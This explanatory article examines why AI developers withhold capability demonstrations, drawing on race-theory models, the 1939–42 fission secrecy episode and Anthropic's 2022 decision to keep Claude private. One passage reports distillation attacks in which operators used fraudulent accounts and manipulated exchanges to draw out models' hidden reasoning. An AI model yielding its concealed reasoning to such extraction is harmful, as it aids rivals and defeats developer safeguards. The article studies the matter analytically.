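# Withholding AI capability demonstrations to avoid speeding up rivals

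## What developers withhold, and how showing it could help a rival

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) usually want to show what their systems can do, because demonstrations attract customers, investors and recruits. Sometimes, though, a company withholds a model, a result or part of a model's output. It may fear misuse, lack the computers to serve the public, or believe that a demonstration would make its competitors move faster. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explicitly expressed this last concern in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It wrote that it generally did not publish research on making AI more capable, because it did not wish to speed up such progress, and that it aimed to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities" even without publication. The company had kept its first Claude model private in 2022.

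A capability demonstration is any public showing that an AI system can do something, whether or not outsiders can use the system. The frontier is the most capable AI at a given date, and the public frontier is the most capable AI that anyone has shown or released by then. The public frontier lags behind the actual one whenever a leading developer keeps its best work private.

A company may want to avoid helping rivals simply to stay ahead, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a safety reason in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). Suppose an advanced system already works, but its developer needs six more months to be able to control it. A developer with a long lead can take that time, while one with rivals close behind may have to give up either the safety work or first place. Bostrom was ambivalent about openness on capabilities in particular, because it might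 make the race closer but also lets governments and the public see what is coming and prepare. He also expected a little more openness to have at most a modest effect on the overall speed of AI development. Withholding a demonstration could therefore leave governments and the public less prepared even if it slows rivals, and it may not slow them much.

### The things a developer can hold back

Most discussion of release concerns access. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based (where other people's software sends requests to the developer's machines), downloadable, and fully open. But what a rival learns also depends on whether it knows the system exists, and a fully closed system may be known to the whole industry or to nobody outside the company.

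A developer withholds the most when it conceals that a result exists. It can do this with an internal-only model, a finished model that it uses but does not release, for as long as nobody discloses it. A developer can also mention a result without demonstrating it, which leaves outsiders no way to judge the claim. In a limited preview, the developer shows everyone what the system produces but lets only chosen testers use it, as OpenAI did when it first showed its video generator Sora.

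A developer can let the public use a model and still withhold its raw chain of thought, the method used to make it, and its weights. The raw chain of thought is the unedited text of the working that a reasoning model writes out before it answers. OpenAI hid this text from users of its o1 model. The method includes the model's design, the training data and the amount of computation. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the model. Anyone who has them, and enough hardware, can run the model without the developer's permission. When a developer lets anyone download them, the model has open weights.

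### Five ways a showing can speed a rival

The simplest way a demonstration can help a rival is by proving that the thing is possible. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, a catalogue of the ways true information can do harm, pointed out that merely demonstrating a nuclear bomb makes it more likely that someone else will set out to build one. The rival benefits from a feasibility signal, which is information that something can be done, but not how to do it. Its effect depends on what the rival believed before. Suppose a rival could try a project for $30 million and would gain $100 million if it worked. If the rival puts the chance of success at one in five, the expected gain is $20 million, less than the cost, so it leaves the project alone. A competitor's demonstration might raise that estimate to four in five, which makes the expected gain $80 million and the project worth starting.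 But a rival that had already put the chance at three in four would have started anyway, so the signal would not change its decision.

A demonstration also shows rivals which line of research is promising. A laboratory may have dozens of projects that it believes would work but only enough staff and computers for a handful, so it benefits from learning which one worked for another developer. Bostrom used the term "attention hazard" for the general problem that drawing attention to an especially promising idea can add risk even when the idea is already public, because it shortens the search. He also warned that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal something may conclude that it is valuable and invest more in it. A developer that conspicuously refuses to discuss one line of work may therefore reveal to rivals that it is worth pursuing.

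Showing a capability may also make a rival hurry. The rival's managers may already know that the capability is possible and worth having, but not act urgently until a competitor threatens their business. Nolan (2026) recounts two such episodes in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. Google, fearing for its search business, declared a "code red" in late 2022 after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Three years later, OpenAI declared its own code red in response to Google's Gemini 3. Investors who have watched one company succeed may also fund its competitors. However, both code reds followed products that people could use, and in the second case Nolan mentions rapid user growth alongside Gemini's gains on benchmarks (standard tests of ability). The episodes are therefore good evidence that a release can alarm a competitor, but weaker evidence that a demonstration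 alone can, and we can't tell from either one how many months the alarm saved.

Some demonstrations give away technical detail. Research papers do this most directly, and developers have cut back on them. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers to keep competitors from benefiting. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), leading developers had by then become reluctant to share even the basic design of their models, and efficiency improvements spread mainly through employees who changed companies.

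The embargo may even have led some researchers to join rivals. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, cites analysts at the data company Zeki who think the tighter publication rules made DeepMind less appealing to researchers. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left in the preceding twelve months, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. DeepMind staff gave other reasons for the departures, including pay and shares in companies about to go public, so nobody can say how many people left because of the embargo.

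Finally, outsiders who can use a model can train another model on its outputs, a technique called distillation. Developers commonly and legitimately use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but a competitor can use it too. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, drew more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes operators who specifically wanted the models' hidden reasoning. They manipulated their exchanges with the models to bring out the hidden text, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database.

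The raw chain of thought is worth this trouble because a final answer leaves out most of the steps that led to it. According to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, OpenAI found that student models did better on coding and defensive security work after training on exact reasoning than after training on summaries of it.

### Which kind of withholding closes which route

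Holding back one thing usually leaves several of these routes open.

| What the developer withholds | What it denies a rival | What a rival can still use |
|---|---|---|
| The existence of the result | All five kinds of help, unless word gets out | Its own research |
| The demonstration, after an announcement | Convincing proof of feasibility; outputs | The direction; some commercial urgency |
| User access, in a limited preview | Outputs in bulk | Proof of feasibility; the direction; urgency; any technical hints in the published samples |
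| The raw chain of thought | The most informative training text; hints about how the model works through a task | Final answers to train on; proof of feasibility; the direction; urgency |
| The method | Published technical detail | Every other route, and whatever former employees know |
| The weights | A copy to run, study and modify | Every other route, including outputs if the public can use the model |

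A developer can keep competitors from learning that a capability is feasible only by concealing the result itself. If it publishes striking results but guards the weights, it protects its property, but competitors still learn that the capability is possible and roughly where to look.

How much a closed route matters depends on the rival's other routes. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a simple way to do the arithmetic. Commey was concerned mainly with misuse, though a well-funded competitor is among the actors the paper considers. Suppose a rival can reach a comparable capability by several independent routes, and route $j$ has a constant chance $\lambda_j$ per year of delivering it. The rival has the capability as soon as any one route delivers, so the rates add up, and the expected wait is

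$$E[T] = \frac{1}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots}$$

If a rival's own research and distillation would each take two years on average, each has a rate of 0.5 per year. The rates sum to 1, so the expected wait with both routes open is one year. If the developer blocks distillation, the wait doubles to two years, a delay of one year. For a stronger rival whose own research would take only six months on average, the expected wait is 4.8 months with distillation and six months without it, so the same restriction delays that rival by about five weeks.

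The independence assumption is doubtful for demonstrations, because a feasibility signal can speed up a rival's research and attract funding for it at once, and Commey's formula rules out such common shocks. But withholding still has the least effect on the competitors that were already closest. According to *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, most other groups that obtained a model like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, did so through incremental research rather than by downloading a copy, until the open-weights model OPT-175B was released in May 2022.

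### Why the motive matters

Outsiders can't tell whether a developer is keeping a model private to avoid helping rivals or for some other reason. The developer may worry that criminals will misuse the model. The model may be too expensive to run for millions of users, or may make mistakes that would embarrass the company. The developer may also want to protect a trade secret. This motive overlaps with worry about rivals but is narrower, because a firm can guard a valuable technique without believing that a public demonstration would speed up anyone else's work.

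Researchers expect these motives to mix. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and asked whether companies would release models that can do AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep such models internal. Interviewees cited competitive advantage as a reason in 12 interviews, limited computing power in 10, and security or the spread of capabilities in 6. Ten interviewees also mentioned financial pressure to release. These are forecasts from a small group (the interviewers had invited 182 people), and they do not establish why any particular company held back any particular model.

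A case counts as evidence about restraint toward rivals only if someone documented that motive. Field and colleagues note that OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further work before releasing GPT-4. Competitors may have seen the model later as a result, but slowing them was not the reason given. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, defends protecting the reasoning of the company's models on grounds of safety and national security. This protection also denies competitors useful training material, as OpenAI surely knows, but that doesn't prove the company intended to slow them.

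The distinction also affects how to judge success. A developer worried about misuse might publicise a dangerous capability widely so that others can prepare, while limiting who can use it. If rivals soon match the capability, that doesn't mean the restriction failed to prevent misuse, and it gives little evidence about whether silence would have slowed them. Stated motives also deserve some suspicion, since a company that could not afford to run a system may prefer to say it held back for the good of the world. A reason the company wrote down when it made the decision deserves more weight than one it gave later.

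### Time to match and time bought

Suppose Lab A has a new capability ready in June. If A demonstrates it immediately, Lab B changes its plans and has something comparable in October. If A stays silent, B develops the capability in December and demonstrates it, believing it is the first to do so.

Time to match is the time between one developer's first showing of a capability and a rival's showing of a comparable one. If A shows its result in June, B matches it in October, so the time to match is four months. Time bought is how much later the rival shows the capability because the first developer withheld it. If A withholds its result, B arrives in December instead of October, so the time bought is two months. The public then sees the capability six months later than it could have, and B gets whatever customers and recruits come with being first.

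Whether two months for six is a good trade depends partly on what A does in the meantime. It could do safety work, or it could keep developing its next model. In the formal model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the longer it takes before rivals can observe a firm's progress, the larger the lead the firm can build before they respond, and the more tempting it is to break an agreement to go slowly.

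The time a rival takes to match a demonstrated capability does not show how long silence would have delayed it. If A demonstrates a capability in June and B matches it in October, the gap is four months even if B was already on course for October, in which case silence would not have delayed B at all. Public dates can also hide a lead. If A has the capability in June but stays silent until the day after B's announcement in December, B will appear to have been first, although A was six months ahead.

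Nobody can observe both of B's dates. If A shows the result in June, researchers can observe the October date but must estimate the December one, and if A stays silent they can observe only the December date. They can derive the missing date from a formal model, using assumptions about how firms respond to one another. They can also ask people at B when they would have finished, though the answers depend on memory and candour. Experiments can test both conditions by training one model with the withheld material and another without it, but only on a small scale and only for the routes that a laboratory can reproduce. Measurements of how quickly rivals matched past capabilities cover the real industry, but they cannot alone separate the effect of a showing from the progress rivals were already making, and developers do not choose at random which results to hide.

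## What formal models predict about secrecy in a technology race

Economists modelled research races, mostly to understand patents, long before AI demonstrations became a concern. Their models can supply Lab B's missing date, but only by assumption. Similar models can also lead to opposite recommendations because firms can hide something in one model that is public in the other. Each model's assumptions therefore deserve as much attention as its result.

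### Learning that the thing can be done

In most early models, firms knew their own chance of success in any given month, so they learned from a competitor's success only that they were behind. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, made that chance (the hazard rate) unknown. When a rival succeeds at an intermediate stage, a firm is less likely to win because it now trails, but it also learns that the project may be easier than it feared, which could shorten its own expected time to success. Choi summed up this reaction as "If you can do that, why not me?" The feasibility signal from a rival's success can outweigh the harm of being behind.

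Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic Research-and-Development Competition with Learning*, looked at what happens while nobody succeeds. Firms become more pessimistic, spend less and may leave the race. A simple version shows the size of the effect. Suppose a laboratory gives a project an even chance of being feasible and, if it is feasible, expects to succeed at a rate of one per year. After $t$ years of failure, its belief that the project is feasible has fallen to

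$$p(t) = \frac{0.5\,e^{-t}}{0.5\,e^{-t} + 0.5}$$

This gives a belief of 27% after one year and 12% after two. If the laboratory would abandon the project at 20%, it quits after about 17 months. A competitor's demonstration in month 16 raises the belief to 100% and keeps the project going. The same demonstration in month one would raise the belief just as high, but the laboratory would have kept working for another 16 months anyway, so the demonstration could at most make it spend more. On this account, a demonstration helps a rival most when the rival is about to give up.

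In Choi's model, each firm automatically knows when the other has solved the first stage. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2016) drops this assumption. In its model, two firms work on a first stage that may be impossible, and a firm that solves it can start on a second stage of known difficulty. If the firm discloses its solution, it collects a reward (from a patent, for instance) but also gives the solution to its rival, and both then race for the final prize. If it keeps the solution secret, it can work on the second stage alone, but it may have to share the first reward if the rival succeeds too. The first stage costs money, either firm can leave at any time, and neither sees the other leave.

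The model has only one symmetric equilibrium, meaning a strategy that neither firm would want to abandon if both were using it. Firms disclose an early success, conceal a later one, and quit if they have had no success by a certain date. Early on, the rival will stay in the race for a long time and may well solve the first stage itself, so a successful firm does better to disclose and take the reward. Close to the quitting date, disclosure would keep a rival from quitting, so the firm conceals its success. If we read the unit of time in Song and Zhao's numerical example as a year, firms disclose any success in the first five weeks, conceal any success in the next ten, and quit if they have had none by then. With research at a quarter of the cost, the disclosure phase grows to 16 months, but the concealment phase still lasts ten weeks.

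This is the strongest case for secrecy in the literature on research races, because the rival may leave for good and never reach the capability. However, disclosure in the model transfers the whole solution, which is far more than a demonstration usually gives away. Firms in the model also can't return after quitting, whereas an AI developer can restart a shelved project the day after a competitor's announcement. The result also depends on the rival being close to quitting. The model's equations imply that when research is expensive, firms quit while they still see a 73% chance that the first stage is solvable, but when it is cheap, they continue until that chance falls to 18%. A company that can afford to keep trying is therefore hard to discourage through secrecy.

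### Several routes to the same knowledge

A rival that sees no demonstration may still learn that the capability exists. It may hear a reliable rumour, as when talk of Claude circulated in 2022 while Anthropic kept the model private, or it may see a third laboratory's demonstration. Suppose each route has a rate of one per year, so that either alone takes a year on average. Under Commey's rule, the rates of independent routes add up, so the combined rate is two per year and the mean wait is six months. If the rival's own experiments would also reveal that the capability exists, at a rate of two per year, the combined rate is four per year and the mean wait is three months.

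| Routes open to the rival | Total rate per year | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rumour only | 1 | 12 months |
| Rumour and a third laboratory's demonstration | 2 | 6 months |
| Rumour, demonstration and own discovery | 4 | 3 months |
| Demonstration and own discovery, with all rumours stopped | 3 | 4 months |

The last row shows how little a developer gains by closing one route among several. Perfect discipline among its staff would add a month.

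The rule comes from a model of the misuse of open weights, so applying it to what competing laboratories know extends it beyond that setting. Actors in that model also choose how hard to search, and those who value a capability more search harder. The rates therefore depend partly on how much the rival wants the capability, and they are probably high for a large competitor.

Commey also asks how much a release adds to what an actor would have had anyway by a given date. If the release is equally useful to everyone, the amount added is proportional to the chance that the actor would still lack the capability, $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the actor's total rate of acquiring it. The same formula works for knowledge. A rival who learns at a total rate of four per year has a 2% chance of still being ignorant after a year, while an official or academic who depends on rumour alone, at one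 per year, has a 37% chance. Withholding can therefore keep the public uninformed for much longer than it does competitors.

A three-month delay in learning is also not the same as three months of time bought. Suppose the rival is twelve months from finishing at its present pace and would work 1.5 times as fast once it knew the capability was possible. If it learns immediately, it finishes in eight months. If it learns after three months, it has nine months of work left, which now takes six, so it finishes in nine. The three months of ignorance bought one month. In general, if the rival learns $d$ months late and the news makes it $s$ times as fast, then

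$$\text{time bought} = d\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

as long as the rival would not have finished before hearing the news. If the rival was already working at full speed, $s$ is 1 and silence buys nothing. If it had not started, $s$ is effectively infinite and silence buys the full three months.

### What a rival can infer from silence

A rival that hears nothing still learns something. Say it gives a competitor a 1/2 chance of having a certain result, and thinks the competitor would stay silent half the time if it did. A competitor without the result is silent for certain. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, the chance that a silent competitor has the result is

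$$\frac{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12}{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1} = \frac13$$

Silence has lowered the rival's belief that the result exists from 1/2 to 1/3. The rival then hears a moderately credible rumour, one that is four times as likely if the result exists as if it doesn't. The odds that the result exists go from 1:2 to 4:2, so the belief rises to 2/3, which is higher than it was before the silence.

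In the same calculation, a reputation for secrecy makes silence less informative. If the competitor would stay silent only one time in ten, silence lowers the belief from 1/2 to 1/11. If it always stays silent, the belief remains at 1/2. A developer with a general policy of withholding therefore reveals nothing by staying silent, but its silence doesn't reassure anyone either. The firms in Song and Zhao's model reason in the same way. In the early phase, when a successful firm would disclose, each month without news is strong evidence that the rival has failed. Later, when a successful firm would conceal, silence is weaker evidence of failure, and pessimism grows more slowly than it would if the rival's failures were visible.

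A developer that used to talk about a subject may be more likely to stop when it has something to hide. If so, its silence makes rivals more confident that it is hiding something. Whether silence conceals anything therefore depends on what the developer did before.

### Fear of being second

A rival might speed up not only because of what it learns but also because it fears losing the advantage of being first. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models two firms that each hold an innovation that improves in random jumps. Each firm decides when to stop and patent what it has, and whoever patents first does better. If the firms can see each other's progress, each is willing to patent a slightly weaker innovation for fear that the other will do so first. This makes the other more fearful, so both patent early. If progress is private, neither knows whether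 the other is close to patenting, and both wait longer, though they still become more anxious as time passes and settle for weaker and weaker innovations.

Secrecy therefore delays disclosure in this model, and a higher chance of leaks brings it forward. This supports laboratory secrecy less than it seems to, because Hopenhayn and Squintani assume that firms improve at a rate that doesn't depend on what they know about each other. Secrecy leaves the pace of research unchanged, so the public frontier falls further behind the actual one. Laboratories may or may not use the extra months for safety work.

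Bai (2022), in *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption*, models two players who don't know whether a project is worthwhile and can pay to investigate before committing to it. The first to commit has an advantage, but neither can see whether the other has committed. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, a patent is public, so firms know that the race is still on. Bai's players may already have lost without knowing it, so they investigate less than they would if moves were visible. For some starting beliefs, there is an equilibrium in which they don't investigate at all, even when investigation is free, because the rival might commit first while they investigate. If the investigation is a test of whether a system works properly, hiding a launch from competitors could make them test less.

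The two models are compatible, since firms can have less reason to rush when they can't see each other's progress but more reason when they can't see whether the other has already launched.

When firms would like to slow down together, secrecy can make this harder. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose how fast to develop, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed), while safety research advances at a fixed speed $g$ between zero and one. Once the more capable system gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pacing means advancing together at the speed of safety research. No equilibrium sustains pacing if the risk is low, but if the risk is high enough, firms can sustain it however long they can hide their progress. At intermediate risk, each firm paces because it expects the other to start racing if it discovers a breach.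 A lag of $L$ before internal progress becomes visible weakens this threat, because a firm that breaks pace can build a secret lead of $L(1-g)$. If safety advances at half speed and the lag is six months, that lead equals three months of full-speed work.

The paper's equations also give the longest lag at which pacing is sustainable. This example uses the profit, discount and safety-speed values from one of the paper's illustrations ($\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$, $r=3$, $g=1/2$) and assumes that the risk is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. The longest lag is about 0.2 units of time at a risk of 0.7 per unit, and about 0.6 at a risk of 0.9. At a risk of 1.0 or more, pacing is sustainable at any lag. The values are illustrative, but they show that how much secrecy is compatible with an agreement depends heavily on how dangerous the firms believe racing to be.

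This is an argument against hiding progress from the other party to an agreement, but it doesn't follow that a company should stage public demonstrations. The paper suggests that an outside evaluator such as METR could work inside the companies and track their research, which would shorten the lag.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) complicates the case for transparency. In its model, two firms develop until they stop for good, and each detects the other's stop only after a random delay. If detection is slow enough, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If detection is fast, every equilibrium ends in a stop. But each firm may also suspect that its rival would never stop, whatever the danger. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can make things worse, because a firm then loses little by waiting for proof that its rival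 has stopped before stopping itself, and so both firms wait. Immediate stopping becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

### When knowing the competition raises the risk

The models so far mostly concern how fast firms move or when they disclose. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how careful they are. In it, $n$ teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner causes a disaster with probability one minus its safety level. Enmity, $e$, measures how bad it is to lose. At $e=1$, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at $e=0$ a team doesn't mind who wins.

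Teams behave differently depending on what they know. Teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, all choose the same safety level, $\mu/(en)$. Teams that know only their own capability $x$ choose $x/(en-e+1)$, so weak teams take the most risk. If everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses $\Delta/e$, where $\Delta$ is its lead over the second team, and a leader with a close rival drops almost all precautions. (In each case the level can't exceed 1.) For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

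| What teams know | Hostile teams, capability matters more ($e=1$, $\mu=1.5$) | Less hostile teams, capability matters less ($e=0.5$, $\mu=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 50% |
| Their own only | 50% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 52% | 67% |

Risk is lowest in both columns when companies don't know their own abilities, but no AI company can choose not to know. Companies can realistically choose only whether to keep that knowledge private or make it public. Making it public raises the risk by two percentage points in the hostile case and lowers it by eleven in the other.

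The model also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, who were writing about states and military technology, allowed for luck. State $i$, with performance $k_i$ (capability minus safety), beats state $j$ with probability

$$\Pr(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{m k_i}}{e^{m k_i} + e^{m k_j}}$$

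where $e$ is now the usual mathematical constant and $m$ is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins 62% of the time if $m=1$ and 99% of the time if $m=10$. Public information has two effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, and states that discover they are close cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the calming effect is the larger one unless the race is highly decisive, so in most cases public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge.

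In both models, chance fixes each team's capability at the start, so no team can become more capable by watching another. The models therefore leave out the effect that worries a developer who withholds a demonstration. They do show that secrecy can change how carefully rivals work, even if it doesn't delay them.

In a 2017 paper on openness, which has no equations of its own, Bostrom worried that a close race would leave the leader no time for safety work. He also distinguished a general rule of openness from one laboratory's decision to be open. A rule that forces everyone to share reduces the reward for inventing things, so investment may fall and progress may slow. One laboratory that opens up by itself doesn't weaken everyone else's incentives in this way, so its openness more plausibly speeds progress, though Bostrom cited a growth model in which such openness crowds out commercial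 research and slows growth. The distinction suggests that one developer's secrecy has a somewhat better chance of slowing the field than industry-wide secrecy, which would also protect the profits that pay for research.

### What would have to be measured

The models describe different circumstances, so they disagree less than they seem to. Someone would have to measure certain quantities to know which model applies to a given act of withholding.

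| Model | Secrecy helps if | Secrecy fails or backfires if | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and Zhao | The rival is about to give up | The rival is committed, or can easily return | The rival's belief in feasibility beforehand, and the belief at which it would quit |
| Commey | Other routes are few and slow | Other routes are many and fast | The rate of each route |
| Hopenhayn and Squintani | Firms fear that a rival will publish first | Leaks are likely | The frequency of leaks, and the value of being first |
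| Bai | (No case for it) | Rivals can't see whether they have already lost | How much testing rivals skip when they fear a hidden launch |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | (No case for it) | Firms want to slow down together at intermediate risk | The lag before rivals see internal progress |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Rivals are hostile and a small lead decides the race | Enmity is low, or luck matters a great deal | How far a small lead raises the chance of winning |

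How much time secrecy gains depends mostly on how late the rival learns of the capability and how much faster it works once it knows. The time the rival takes to match the capability is much easier to measure, but it doesn't show either one. Measuring them would require dated records from inside the rival company that show when staff first took the capability seriously, what they were doing at the time, and how many people and computers they moved afterwards. Such records usually come out decades later, if ever, though they have come out for nuclear fission.

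### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1942

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that bombarding uranium with neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. By the end of January physicists everywhere knew about fission, and nobody could have kept it secret from Germany. Physicists did not yet know whether each fission released enough new neutrons to split further nuclei. If it did, a chain reaction was possible, and perhaps a bomb.

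Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, wanted to keep secret whether fission releases neutrons. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was likely to look for these neutrons, and raised the idea of not publishing. Joliot's group went ahead and reported in *Nature* on 18 March that fission did release neutrons. Szilard's and Enrico Fermi's groups at Columbia University had found the same thing, and they sent their papers to the *Physical Review* but asked the journal to delay publication. In early April Joliot turned down a formal proposal for joint silence, saying it came too late because the American press had already heard about related work in Washington. The Columbia papers then came out, and on 22 April the Paris group published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission, above the true figure of about 2.5.

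This episode fits the model in which several groups can reach the same result independently. The Paris and Columbia groups submitted their first results about a week apart, and physicists in Leningrad made similar measurements that spring. The question was obvious and so many groups were working on it that one group's silence could delay the answer only by weeks. Szilard needed every group to agree to withhold its results, so a single refusal was enough to end the plan. Joliot's decision to publish also seems to reflect a fear of being second, since his group could expect others to publish the same result if it did not.

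The Germans reacted within days of the second Paris paper. On 24 April, two days after it appeared, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth in Hamburg wrote to the War Office about the possibility of a nuclear explosive, and on 29 April officials met in Berlin to discuss uranium. The paper seems to have acted as a feasibility signal, but the dates don't show how many months the Germans would have needed without the Paris papers. The March paper was already in print, Hahn's laboratory was in Berlin, and German physicists could do the measurement themselves.

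Szilard had more success keeping results on graphite secret. To keep a chain reaction going in natural uranium, a reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940, measurements at Columbia showed that sufficiently pure graphite would work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish, and Fermi objected strongly, but the university's George Pegram sided with Szilard and the result stayed private. In early 1941 Walther Bothe measured graphite in Heidelberg and found that it absorbed too many neutrons, almost certainly because his sample was impure. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which it could get in quantity only from one plant in Norway.

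This case met nearly all the conditions under which secrecy helps in the models. The Germans had one main way to find out whether graphite would work, it had just given them a wrong result, and they were ready to give up on the material. A published American figure would have led them to check again. Even so, it is uncertain how much time secrecy gained. Some German scientists suspected impurities, and army officials seem to have judged that purifying enough graphite would cost too much. The German project also had far less money and staff than the American one, so a graphite reactor might not have led to a bomb during the war. Szilard withheld a measurement, which was part of the method, from rivals who already believed that a reactor was possible, so the case is better evidence for keeping technical details private than for hiding the fact that something works.

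During 1940 American physicists and journal editors extended the silence to nearly all research on fission. In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals in a library in Voronezh. He had helped to discover that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously, and he wanted to see how others had responded. He found no response, and no papers on fission from the leading American physicists. He concluded that they were working in secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

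Flerov reversed the usual inference from silence by treating it as evidence that the Americans had something to hide. Suppose he had started with a 20% belief in a secret American project, and the disappearance of a whole subject from the journals was ten times likelier if there was one. His odds would have risen from 1 to 4 to 10 to 4, a probability of about 71%. He could have inferred nothing from the silence of a field that had always been quiet. But Soviet intelligence had already obtained British reports on the bomb in the autumn of 1941, which journal editors could not have prevented. In September 1942 the Soviet government ordered work on uranium to resume, and historians can't say with confidence how much Flerov's letter contributed.

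Secrecy also kept the Americans from knowing how the Germans were doing. Emery-Xu and colleagues say this uncertainty was part of why the American project put speed ahead of safety, even though the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. They also quote Albert Einstein, who had helped alert President Roosevelt, as saying he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail. By early 1942 the German army had concluded that it would not get a bomb in time to affect the war, and it kept that conclusion secret too.

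## Case record: Anthropic keeps Claude private in 2022

In 2022 Anthropic faced a choice much like Szilard's. It had a chatbot, Claude, that it thought could start a race, and it knew that a few other groups could build something similar. It kept Claude private. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that holding back probably gained the world a few months. Reporting on OpenAI suggests that rumours of Claude led it to release ChatGPT months early. Both claims can be true, because the race could have started later than if Anthropic had launched Claude openly but earlier than if OpenAI had heard nothing about it.

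### The dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring or summer 2022 | Anthropic finishes the first Claude and decides not to release it |
| 11 November 2022 | The crypto exchange FTX, whose founder had led Anthropic's latest funding round, goes bankrupt |
| About 17 November 2022 | OpenAI's executives tell staff to launch a chatbot in two weeks |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
| 8 March 2023 | Anthropic publishes its reasons for having kept Claude private |
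| 14 March 2023 | Anthropic launches Claude, and OpenAI launches GPT-4, on the same day |

Sources disagree about when Claude was ready. Anthropic wrote that it trained the first version in the spring of 2022. Perrigo wrote in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME profile, that the company finished training Claude that summer, about three months before ChatGPT's release, which points to late August. Reuters, in a June 2026 story that Daily Sabah reprinted, put the training in early 2022, but it was relying on Anthropic's statement, so "early 2022" probably means spring.

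The spring and summer dates may refer to different stages of training. Developers first train a model to predict text and then train it further to hold a useful conversation, and the second stage can take months. Anthropic has not confirmed that this explains the gap. Claude was ready six to nine months before ChatGPT's launch if the spring date is right, or three months before if it was ready in late August.

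Either way, the launch dates obscure this lead. ChatGPT came out 104 days before Claude, which makes it look as if Anthropic needed that long to match OpenAI.

### Anthropic's reasons

In March 2023, Anthropic gave two reasons for keeping the first Claude private in 2022. It had chosen to use the model for safety research, and it generally tried to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities". It said it was now deploying Claude because "the gap between it and the public state of the art is smaller".

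That condition makes sense only if Anthropic was worried about other developers. A launch alarms competitors less, and teaches them less, once they have seen something nearly as good. OpenAI's launch of a chatbot, by contrast, did not make the safety research on Claude any more complete.

Safety research was the main reason given in 2023 for keeping Claude private, but Amodei's later accounts put the risk of a race with rivals first. He told Perrigo in May 2024 that the aim had been to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems, and that the decision was probably right but "not totally clear-cut". On a podcast in February 2026, NDTV reported, he said Anthropic had feared an arms race that would leave too little time to build the systems safely.

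By 2024, though, Anthropic had a reputation for restraint to protect. It also had ordinary reasons not to run a public chatbot in 2022. It had about 50 employees, while OpenAI had around 375 and ChatGPT still suffered frequent outages. In early 2023, the *New York Times* estimated that ChatGPT was probably costing OpenAI millions of dollars a week to run (article reprinted in Khaleej Times). At an assumed $3 million a week, a similar service would have cost Anthropic about $156 million a year, more than a quarter of the $580 million it raised in April 2022. No published account says that cost decided the matter, but someone at Anthropic very likely considered it.

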